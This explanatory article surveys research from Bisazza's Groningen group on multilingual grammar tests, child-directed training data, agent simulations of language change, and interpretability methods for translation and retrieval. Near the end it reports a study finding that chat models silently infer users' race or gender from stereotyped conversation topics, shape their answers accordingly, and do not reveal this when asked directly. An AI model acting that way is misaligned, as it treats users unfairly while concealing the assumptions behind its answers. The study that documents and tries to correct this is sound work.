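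Goldfish's average was only slightly higher than Gemma's, but its models are hundreds of times smaller. The Goldfish models were significantly better than every other model on 14 languages, while Llama was best on two and Gemma on three. Jumelet and colleagues concluded that regional projects may serve speakers of neglected languages better than adding those languages to a large multilingual model.

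Verb agreement is limited evidence for that conclusion, because a model can get every verb ending right and still be useless for answering questions. The team also could not tell whether Goldfish did better because of the amount and quality of its data or because each of its models handles only one language.

Some of the other results bear directly on the Vidi. Models process words in pieces, and they made more mistakes when the correct verb form had more pieces than the wrong one, which is a reason to look for better ways of splitting words, particularly in languages with long and varied verb forms. Turning a model into a chat assistant lowered its score by 3.3 points on average. Attractors still reduced the models' preference for the correct sentence, but the distance between subject and verb, which had mattered so much in Bisazza's 2018 comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, no longer did.

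Other researchers have since found MultiBLiMP rather easy. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it "fairly simple", since even the Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026) instead tests polarity items such as "ever", which fits in "nobody has ever left" but not in "somebody has ever left". On Greek, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 97.9% on MultiBLiMP and 79.3% on BLiMPPI. For Icelandic, the average of six models fell from 86.4% to 66.7%, though on only 47 pairs. A high MultiBLiMP score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the rest of a language's grammar.

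### Does child-directed language help?

Earlier work gave some reason to expect that it would. In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a model on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English speech to children. On their grammar test, it did about as well as a much larger model trained on 30 billion tokens of adult text.

In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues checked whether this held more widely. They trained small Transformers from scratch on transcripts of adults talking to children, and others on the same number of words from Wikipedia. Each training set had 4.3 million words for English, 3.8 million for German or 2.3 million for French. They trained one type of model to fill in missing words and another to predict the next word, and ran every version three times.

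The table gives the percentage of minimal pairs that the next-word models got right.

| Test | Language | Trained on speech to children | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, many kinds of grammar | English | 61 | 61 |
| Zorro, with words suited to children | English | 76 | 69 |
| CLAMS, agreement only | English | 60 | 71 |
| | French | 64 | 80 |
| | German | 69 | 81 |
| FIT-CLAMS, words chosen from speech to children | English | 63 | 72 |
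| | French | 78 | 86 |
| | German | 73 | 83 |
| FIT-CLAMS, words chosen from Wikipedia | English | 63 | 75 |
| | French | 67 | 88 |
| | German | 69 | 82 |

Training on speech to children gave better results only on Zorro, the test that Huebner and colleagues had designed. Part of that advantage came from test items about questions, and questions make up 40% of the English transcripts. The models that filled in missing words showed no advantage on Zorro (66% against 67%) and also did worse on CLAMS after training on speech to children.

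The comparison could still have been unfair because of the vocabulary. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the transcripts and five times in the Wikipedia sample, so a test that used the word often would favour the models trained on transcripts for reasons unrelated to grammar. Padovani and colleagues designed FIT-CLAMS to remove this problem. They used only nouns and verbs that occur in both sets of texts, picked some from each of ten frequency levels, and made one version of the test from each source. They also kept the verb the same within each pair of sentences and changed the subject ("the farmer arrives", "the farmers arrives"), so that the score would not depend on how a model splits two different verb forms. The Wikipedia models scored higher in all three languages, even on the version with words chosen from speech to children.

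Padovani and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia is better because a model can handle repetitive text by memorising it, whereas varied text forces it to generalise. The transcripts are far more repetitive than Wikipedia, and their English sentences average six words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia. Word frequency explained less of the behaviour of the more accurate models, as this account predicts, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.34, p = 0.10).

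This counts against the simplest version of the Vidi's plan, which is to replace only the training text. It is less decisive for the plan as a whole, because none of the three languages has as many word forms as Turkish or Russian. Padovani and colleagues also point out that their models learned from a fixed set of texts, while children talk with people who respond to them. Speech to children might help a learner that can take part in the conversation.

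Speech to children might also help with something other than grammar, namely learning what verbs mean. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) removed either the syntax or the information about which words occur together from texts, trained models on them, and measured how well the models learned verb meanings. Removing the syntax hurt all the models, but those trained on speech to children or speech between adults held up better than those trained on written text. The advantage may therefore belong to spoken language in general.

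### Simulating how languages change

Bisazza also works with Tessa Verhoef in Leiden, using much smaller networks to study people instead of technology. Languages with a flexible word order, such as Russian and Turkish, tend to use case marking on nouns to show who does what to whom, while languages with a fixed order, such as English, mostly do without it. One explanation is that speakers avoid the effort of conveying information the listener already has.

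Psychologists had found in the laboratory that people learning an invented language used optional case markers more if its word order was flexible. This trade-off between case marking and word order did not clearly appear in earlier simulations with neural networks, including those that *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability* (2021) took as its starting point. A common explanation was that networks lack the human tendency to save effort. In *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*, Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023) tried another explanation, that in most of those simulations the networks only had to imitate a language and never had to use it to communicate.

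They took two invented languages from the experiment with people. In the first, the order is always subject, object, verb, so "Tom chases Jerry" is *Tom Jerry chase*. In the second, the object comes before the subject half the time, so *Tom Jerry chase* could mean that either is chasing the other. In both languages, the marker *mk* follows two thirds of objects and identifies them as objects. The marker is redundant in the first language but often essential in the second.

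Training had two stages. First, a "speaker" network learned to turn meanings into sentences and a "listener" network learned the reverse, both from correct examples. There were 720 possible meanings, built from ten characters and eight actions, and the team held back a third of them for testing. Then the two networks practised together. The speaker produced a sentence u, the listener tried to recover the meaning, and both received the reward

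r = log p(action | u) + log p(doer | u) + log p(receiver | u)

where each p is the probability that the listener gave to the correct answer. The reward is highest, at zero, when the listener is certain and right. Nothing in it favours short sentences.

After the first stage, the networks reproduced the proportions in their examples, marking about two thirds of objects. During the second stage, speakers of the fixed-order language steadily dropped the redundant marker, and 17 of the 20 pairs of networks ended up with shorter sentences, as had 14 of 20 people in the human experiment. In the flexible-order language, understanding of new meanings rose from 38.7% to 61.5%. Across the 20 pairs, those that used fewer words left more ambiguity, the trade-off the team was looking for.

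The networks matched people only in part. Most people who learned the flexible language kept both word orders and used the marker more. Most of the networks came to use mostly one order, with the object first, and used the marker somewhat less, on about 55% of objects. Several people found a way to be both briefer and clearer, but only one pair of networks did. That pair put the subject first 76% of the time and kept the marker mainly for the other order. Communication between most pairs also broke down late in training, which Lian and colleagues attribute to a known weakness of the training algorithm. The results therefore describe the networks at their best, not in a stable state. They still show that the trade-off can arise without a built-in preference for saving effort.

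### The case for small experiments

In 2025, Bisazza gave a keynote on these two lines of research, the agents and the models trained on speech to children, at NoDaLiDa, the Nordic conference on computational linguistics. Researchers have used small neural networks and toy languages to study human language for decades. She argued that this still makes sense now that large language models exist, because learning about language from a network requires control over its training data, how it is built and how it learns, which is usually impossible with a large model. She did not want the field to put all its effort into evaluating large models.

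In one study from Bisazza's group, Lian and colleagues could attribute the change in their networks' languages to communication because they had measured the same networks before it began. In another, Jumelet and colleagues had no such control. Most developers had not published their training data, so the team had to use each language's share of the web to estimate how much text in that language the models were trained on, and could not establish why Goldfish did better.

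The most serious problem with small experiments is that their results may not hold for larger networks. Bisazza's 2018 finding that LSTMs handle agreement better than Transformers is an example. Small models also differ from children in most of the ways that large ones do, as Padovani and colleagues acknowledge of their own. Dirk Hovy of Bocconi University, another keynote speaker at the conference, emphasised that large models have freed researchers from many technical details and let them turn to bigger questions, such as what it means to understand language. These positions are compatible, and Bisazza's group does both kinds of research. A small experiment can show that a cause is enough to produce an effect, but a separate study is needed to find out whether it does so in a large model or a child.

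### InCLow

Bisazza founded InCLow (Interpretable, Cognitively inspired, Low-resource Language Models) at Groningen as part of GroNLP, the university's larger computational linguistics group. On its website, InCLow lists two questions that guide its projects: how to build reliable language technology for many different languages, and what researchers can learn about human language in the process.

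Jaap Jumelet led the work on MultiBLiMP and on BabyBabelLM, a multilingual collection of the kind of language that children might encounter. Francesca Padovani led the two studies of speech to children, and in May 2026 the group released her tools for analysing the grammar of such speech automatically. Ezgi Başar has led work on tests of Turkish grammar. Yuqing Zhang, whom Bisazza supervises with Verhoef and Gertjan van Noord, simulates how words change and how people name colours. Jirui Qi began a doctorate in 2023 with Bisazza and Raquel Fernández, and has worked on systems that look up documents before answering. Anais Almendra, a master's student from the University of Chile, visited the group for three months in 2025 and worked on the word structure of Mapudungun, an endangered language.

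In January 2026 GroNLP announced a research master's degree in natural language processing, starting that September. It combines technical training in generative AI for language with what the group calls a "human-centred perspective".

Two of Bisazza's doctoral students defended their theses in December 2025. Yuchen Lian's thesis, defended in Leiden, was on the agent simulations. Gabriele Sarti, whom Bisazza had supervised since 2021 with Malvina Nissim and Grzegorz Chrupała, received his doctorate cum laude for *From Insights to Impact: Actionable Interpretability for Neural Machine Translation*. In April 2026 the European Association for Machine Translation named it the best thesis on machine translation completed at a European institution in 2025.

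## Interpretability research at Groningen, 2022–2026

Much of Bisazza's interpretability research at Groningen was with Gabriele Sarti, her doctoral student, and began with the needs of translators. A translator who corrects machine output would like to know which words to distrust and why the system chose them. In 2022 they and two colleagues published DivEMT, a study of how much effort post-editing takes in six languages. In *QE4PE*, a later study of professional translators, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) describe their aim as methods that "complement rather than replace human expertise".

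### Feature attribution and Inseq

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) examine a multilingual model's translation of "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as *De leraar verliest zijn baan* ("The teacher loses his job"). They scored each word's influence on *zijn* ("his") by multiplying the numbers that represent the word by their gradients, which measure how much the probability of *zijn* would change if those numbers changed slightly. The model's input also includes the Dutch words it has already generated, so those words get scores too.

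| | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for *zijn* | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The highest score belongs to "her", which the model mistranslated as *zijn* ("his"). The score measures the size of a word's influence, not whether the word made *zijn* more or less likely. The English "teacher" had little influence, but *leraar*, a male teacher, did matter. Perhaps the model produced a masculine noun and then matched the pronoun to it. Replacing *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht* raised the probability of *haar* ("her") by 0.20, which supports that explanation.

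Inseq is a free Python library that runs such analyses in a few lines of code. Most earlier tools were for classification, which requires one set of scores per text, while text generation requires a new set for every word. Inseq also offers contrastive attribution, which scores what made a model write one word instead of another. Bisazza is an author of the 2023 paper and a 2024 follow-up, although her name is missing from the first paper's author list on InCLow's *Publications* page.

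Another experiment in the 2023 paper gives reason for caution, because its conclusion depended on the choice of attribution method. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it". Given 49 sentences of the form "*O* is a [occupation]", a translation model wrote "she" only five times. The team checked whether the occupation word got a higher attribution score when the real occupation was more dominated by one sex. For the same model and sentences, the correlation was weak but significant with two methods (0.25 and 0.22), while with a third, Integrated Gradients, it was 0.09 and could have been chance.

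### PECoRe

PECoRe finds where a translation depends on earlier sentences and which earlier words caused it. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied it to a passage from Wikipedia. In the first sentence, a mob of market women forces the frightened king and Madam Elizabeth to return to Paris. In the next, "they" travel back in a carriage. French needs the masculine *ils* because the pair includes a man. The model wrote *ils* when it translated the second sentence alone, but the feminine *elles* when it was also given the first.

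PECoRe starts with the translation that the model produced with the earlier sentence. It runs the same French words through the model again without that sentence, and at each position compares the two sets of predictions:

D = Σᵥ P(v | with context) · log [P(v | with context) / P(v | without context)]

The sum runs over every word v in the model's vocabulary, and D is zero if the earlier sentence makes no difference. PECoRe flags words whose D is far above the average for the sentence, here *elles*. It then computes the gradient of D for each word c of the earlier sentence:

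score(c) = ‖∇c D‖

A high score means that a slight change to c would strongly affect the shift in predictions. Here the words "mob of market women" had the high scores, so the model had apparently matched the pronoun to the wrong people.

The team tested PECoRe on 650 English–French translations in which people had marked the words that depend on context and the clues that determine their translation. They first had to train the translation models to use context. Training raised the share of film and television dialogues in which the larger of two related models chose the right pronoun from 16% to 83%. In 58% of the dialogues, it was right only with the context. In the other 25%, it was also right without it, which the team attributes to tendencies such as defaulting to the masculine. For words with two meanings, such as "bow", the model was right in 38% of cases, but in only 10% did it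 need the context.

D was among the best measures for finding context-dependent words. Gradients found the clues more dependably than attention weights, which Bisazza had used for a similar purpose in 2016. The best attention mechanism did well when the team specified which words to explain, but lost the most accuracy when PECoRe had to find those words. All the methods varied widely from one example to the next.

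These tests measure plausibility, or agreement with human judgment. Some of PECoRe's apparent mistakes were correct. It flagged *vous* and *toi*, the formal and informal "you", which do depend on earlier sentences, but the annotators had marked only gender. Plausibility differs from faithfulness, which is whether the scores reflect what the model did. The market women are an implausible reason for *elles*, and finding such reasons is one of the method's main uses.

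### MIRAGE

Many chat systems retrieve documents and give them to the model with the user's question. To let users check the answer, developers can instruct the model to cite its sources. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that two small chat models from 2023, Zephyr and Llama 2, left 54.5% and 62.4% of their sentences without a citation. A separate model can instead check which documents support each sentence, but a document can support a sentence that the chat model wrote from memory.

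MIRAGE adapts PECoRe to this problem by treating the retrieved documents as the context. It flags each answer word y whose predictions shift by at least one standard deviation more than the average for the answer. It then finds the word y′ that the model would have written there without the documents, and scores each document word c:

score(c) = ‖∇c (p(y) − p(y′))‖

For each flagged word, MIRAGE keeps the document words with the three highest scores, or those in the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. A sentence gets the citations of all its flagged words.

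The first test used 1,144 answers to questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. People had judged whether each document supported the answer. MIRAGE matched their judgments in 83.4% of cases, or 86.7% after the team used 142 other annotated examples to set its threshold. A checking model with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2% when the team first translated everything into English, and 68.0% without translation.

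The second test used longer answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Precision is the share of citations that were correct, recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully supported, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
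| Llama 2 | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE was clearly better for Zephyr. For Llama 2 it found more sources, but more of its citations were wrong. These figures are less certain than those from the first test, because there were no human judgments and the team used the checking model to judge the citations instead. One answer stated that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, but the retrieved document explains only how to stop a siren that is already sounding. Zephyr cited the document, and the checking model classified it as support. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues consider correct but the checking model would count as an error.

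MIRAGE needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on models that companies keep closed. It also needs more compute for larger models and longer documents.

### Reliability

An attribution method should at least give similar results when researchers repeat the measurement. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, including Bisazza, tested this on speech in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025). They trained the same model nine times for each task, changing only the random starting point. The tasks were to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the content of a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the nine versions gave almost identical answers.

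The team then applied four attribution methods to each version and took the 20% of each recording with the highest scores. For every pair of versions, they measured how much of that 20% was the same, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and about 0.2 is chance. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent method, but it still scored below 0.5 on most tasks. Another method, LIME, was often barely better than chance. Averaging the scores over whole words did not solve the problem. Agreement was acceptable only when the team removed whole words from the recording and measured the effect, and only for spoken commands, where one or two words usually decide the answer.

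The test assumes that all nine versions rely on the same parts of a recording. That is doubtful for gender and speaker identity, because a voice is recognisable throughout. Two versions could rely on different moments and both be right, and the low agreement would then reflect a real difference between them, not an error in the methods. Low agreement still makes it hard to generalise from one model's scores to how such models work. The task is easier for PECoRe and MIRAGE, since text is already divided into words or pieces of words, but the Turkish example shows that the choice of method matters for text as well.

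### Error highlights for translators

The QE4PE study tested whether highlighting likely errors helps professional translators. It involved 42 of them, 24 of whom did the main post-editing, from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Each translator worked with one of four kinds of highlighting:

- none
- words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
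- words that XCOMET, a model trained on human error annotations, marked as wrong
- words about which the translation model itself was uncertain

To measure uncertainty, Sarti and colleagues ran the translation model ten times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and calculated how much each word's log-probability varied.

No kind of highlighting made translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those given highlights worked more slowly with them than without them on biomedical texts, but two thirds worked faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlighted medical terms prompt translators to check terminology, while problems of style are quick to fix. Only three people worked with each kind of highlighting in each language, and individual speeds differed greatly, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

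Highlights changed what translators edited, but the effect differed between Italian and Dutch. The last two columns of the table cover translators who saw no highlights, and show how many times as likely they were to edit text that a method would have highlighted as they were to edit other text. For random highlights, the ratio was 1.20 in Italian and 1.14 in Dutch.

| Highlights | Text edited, Italian | Text edited, Dutch | Likelier to need editing, Italian | Likelier to need editing, Dutch |
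|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | – | – |
| Earlier translators | 12% | 10% | 6.00 | 2.55 |
| Trained detector | 16% | 9% | 3.50 | 2.33 |
| Model's uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 2.75 | 1.83 |

Highlights made the Italian translators edit more than twice as much, while the Dutch translators edited less and concentrated on the highlighted words. All three methods found real problems, but the highlighting itself probably prompted some of the extra Italian edits.

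Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the team had planted, such as reversed negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than those without. But most reported that highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors, and several called them "more of an eye distraction". Even highlights based on other translators' corrections were unpopular. Sarti and colleagues conclude that more accurate error detection may not be enough to make highlights useful, and that new tools should reduce the mental effort of post-editing as well as the time it takes.

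### Error detection and human disagreement

In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of error detection from a model's internals with that of trained detectors in 12 translation directions. For the QE4PE texts they had corrections by six translators per language, so they could also measure how well each translator's edits matched those of the other five. In the table, average precision summarises performance across all thresholds, and F1 is for the best threshold.

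| Method | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Spread of attention (average) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Model's uncertainty over ten runs | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Largest XCOMET, standard labels | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Largest XCOMET, error probabilities | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Human translators (average) | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The model's own uncertainty did better than the standard labels of XCOMET, a detector trained to find translation errors. XCOMET normally marks a word as right or wrong, and in one test on Italian it found only about 26–32% of the errors. It became the best automatic method when the team instead used the probability it assigned to an error. Sarti and colleagues put it on par with the average translator. That holds for average precision, but translators are still ahead on F1, and average precision favours graded scores over yes-or-no decisions such as a translator's edits.

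The translators' own scores are low because they often disagreed about what to change. With only one translator's corrections as the answer key, the leading methods score too close together to rank reliably, and a different translator could change the order. The team therefore recommends using several translators' corrections. As they added more translators, the model's uncertainty correlated better with how many of them had changed a word, so it may help predict where translators will disagree.

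### Steering translation style

Researchers can also use a model's internals to change its output, a technique called steering. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025), Scalena, Sarti and colleagues tried to make models translate novels in a particular translator's style. They used novels in seven languages, each with two published English translations. A classifier could tell the two translators and the machine apart with 86% accuracy on average. Two people who tried to distinguish human from machine translations of *Pinocchio* were only about 60% accurate.

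The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector z as a much longer list of features h(z), most of them zero:

z ≈ h(z)W + b

Here W and b are learned numbers that turn the features back into the original vector. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property of the text. The team gave the model 20 examples in the desired style and 20 in another style, and selected the 40 features that best distinguished them. During translation, they raised the features of the desired style to their usual level and lowered those of the other style.

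On the smallest model, the classifier gave the target translator an average probability of 0.10 after a plain instruction, 0.24 when the prompt included 20 examples, and 0.27 with steering. An automatic measure of translation quality hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms prompting and other kinds of steering, but the advantage over prompting is small. On Llama 3.1, an existing method that trains a small adjustment to the internal vectors scored 0.38, while theirs scored 0.33.

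The classifier is also an imperfect measure of style. When the team made the steering extremely strong, the classifier rated the output in some languages as almost certainly human, although much of the text had become incoherent. The evidence about the mechanism is more convincing. A separate, simple classifier trained to recognise the effect of examples in the prompt also recognised successful steering with 93–94% accuracy, so prompting and steering seem to change the model's internals in similar ways.

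### Stereotyped guesses about users

In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández used steering to correct chat models' assumptions about users. They argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether and how this affects its answers.

The team wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks three chat models about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Only some users state their age, gender, race or social class at the start. To find out what the models inferred about the users, the team trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the models' internal vectors. Bisazza had used similar probes in 2018 to study French grammar in translation systems.

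After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases for Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The exact numbers may not be reliable, because the team trained the probes only on users' introductions, and after neutral conversations the probes tended to classify users of Gemma and Llama as children. But some answers also reflected the assumption that the user was Asian. When a user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

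Asking the models directly would not have revealed this, because their answers to questions such as "What is my race?" named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Users stating who they were did not always help either. When the topics suggested a different gender from the one the user had given, the probe showed Llama assigning the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

To correct the models, the team added a multiple of the probe's weights for the right group to the internal vectors. This worked well for users who had stated their group. At the end of the conversation, the models ranked that group as the most likely in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. Their answers also mentioned the group more often. When the multiple was too large, however, the answer consisted only of the group's name.

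The method failed for users who had not stated their group. When the team steered the models towards "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in their answers to requests for advice or stories.
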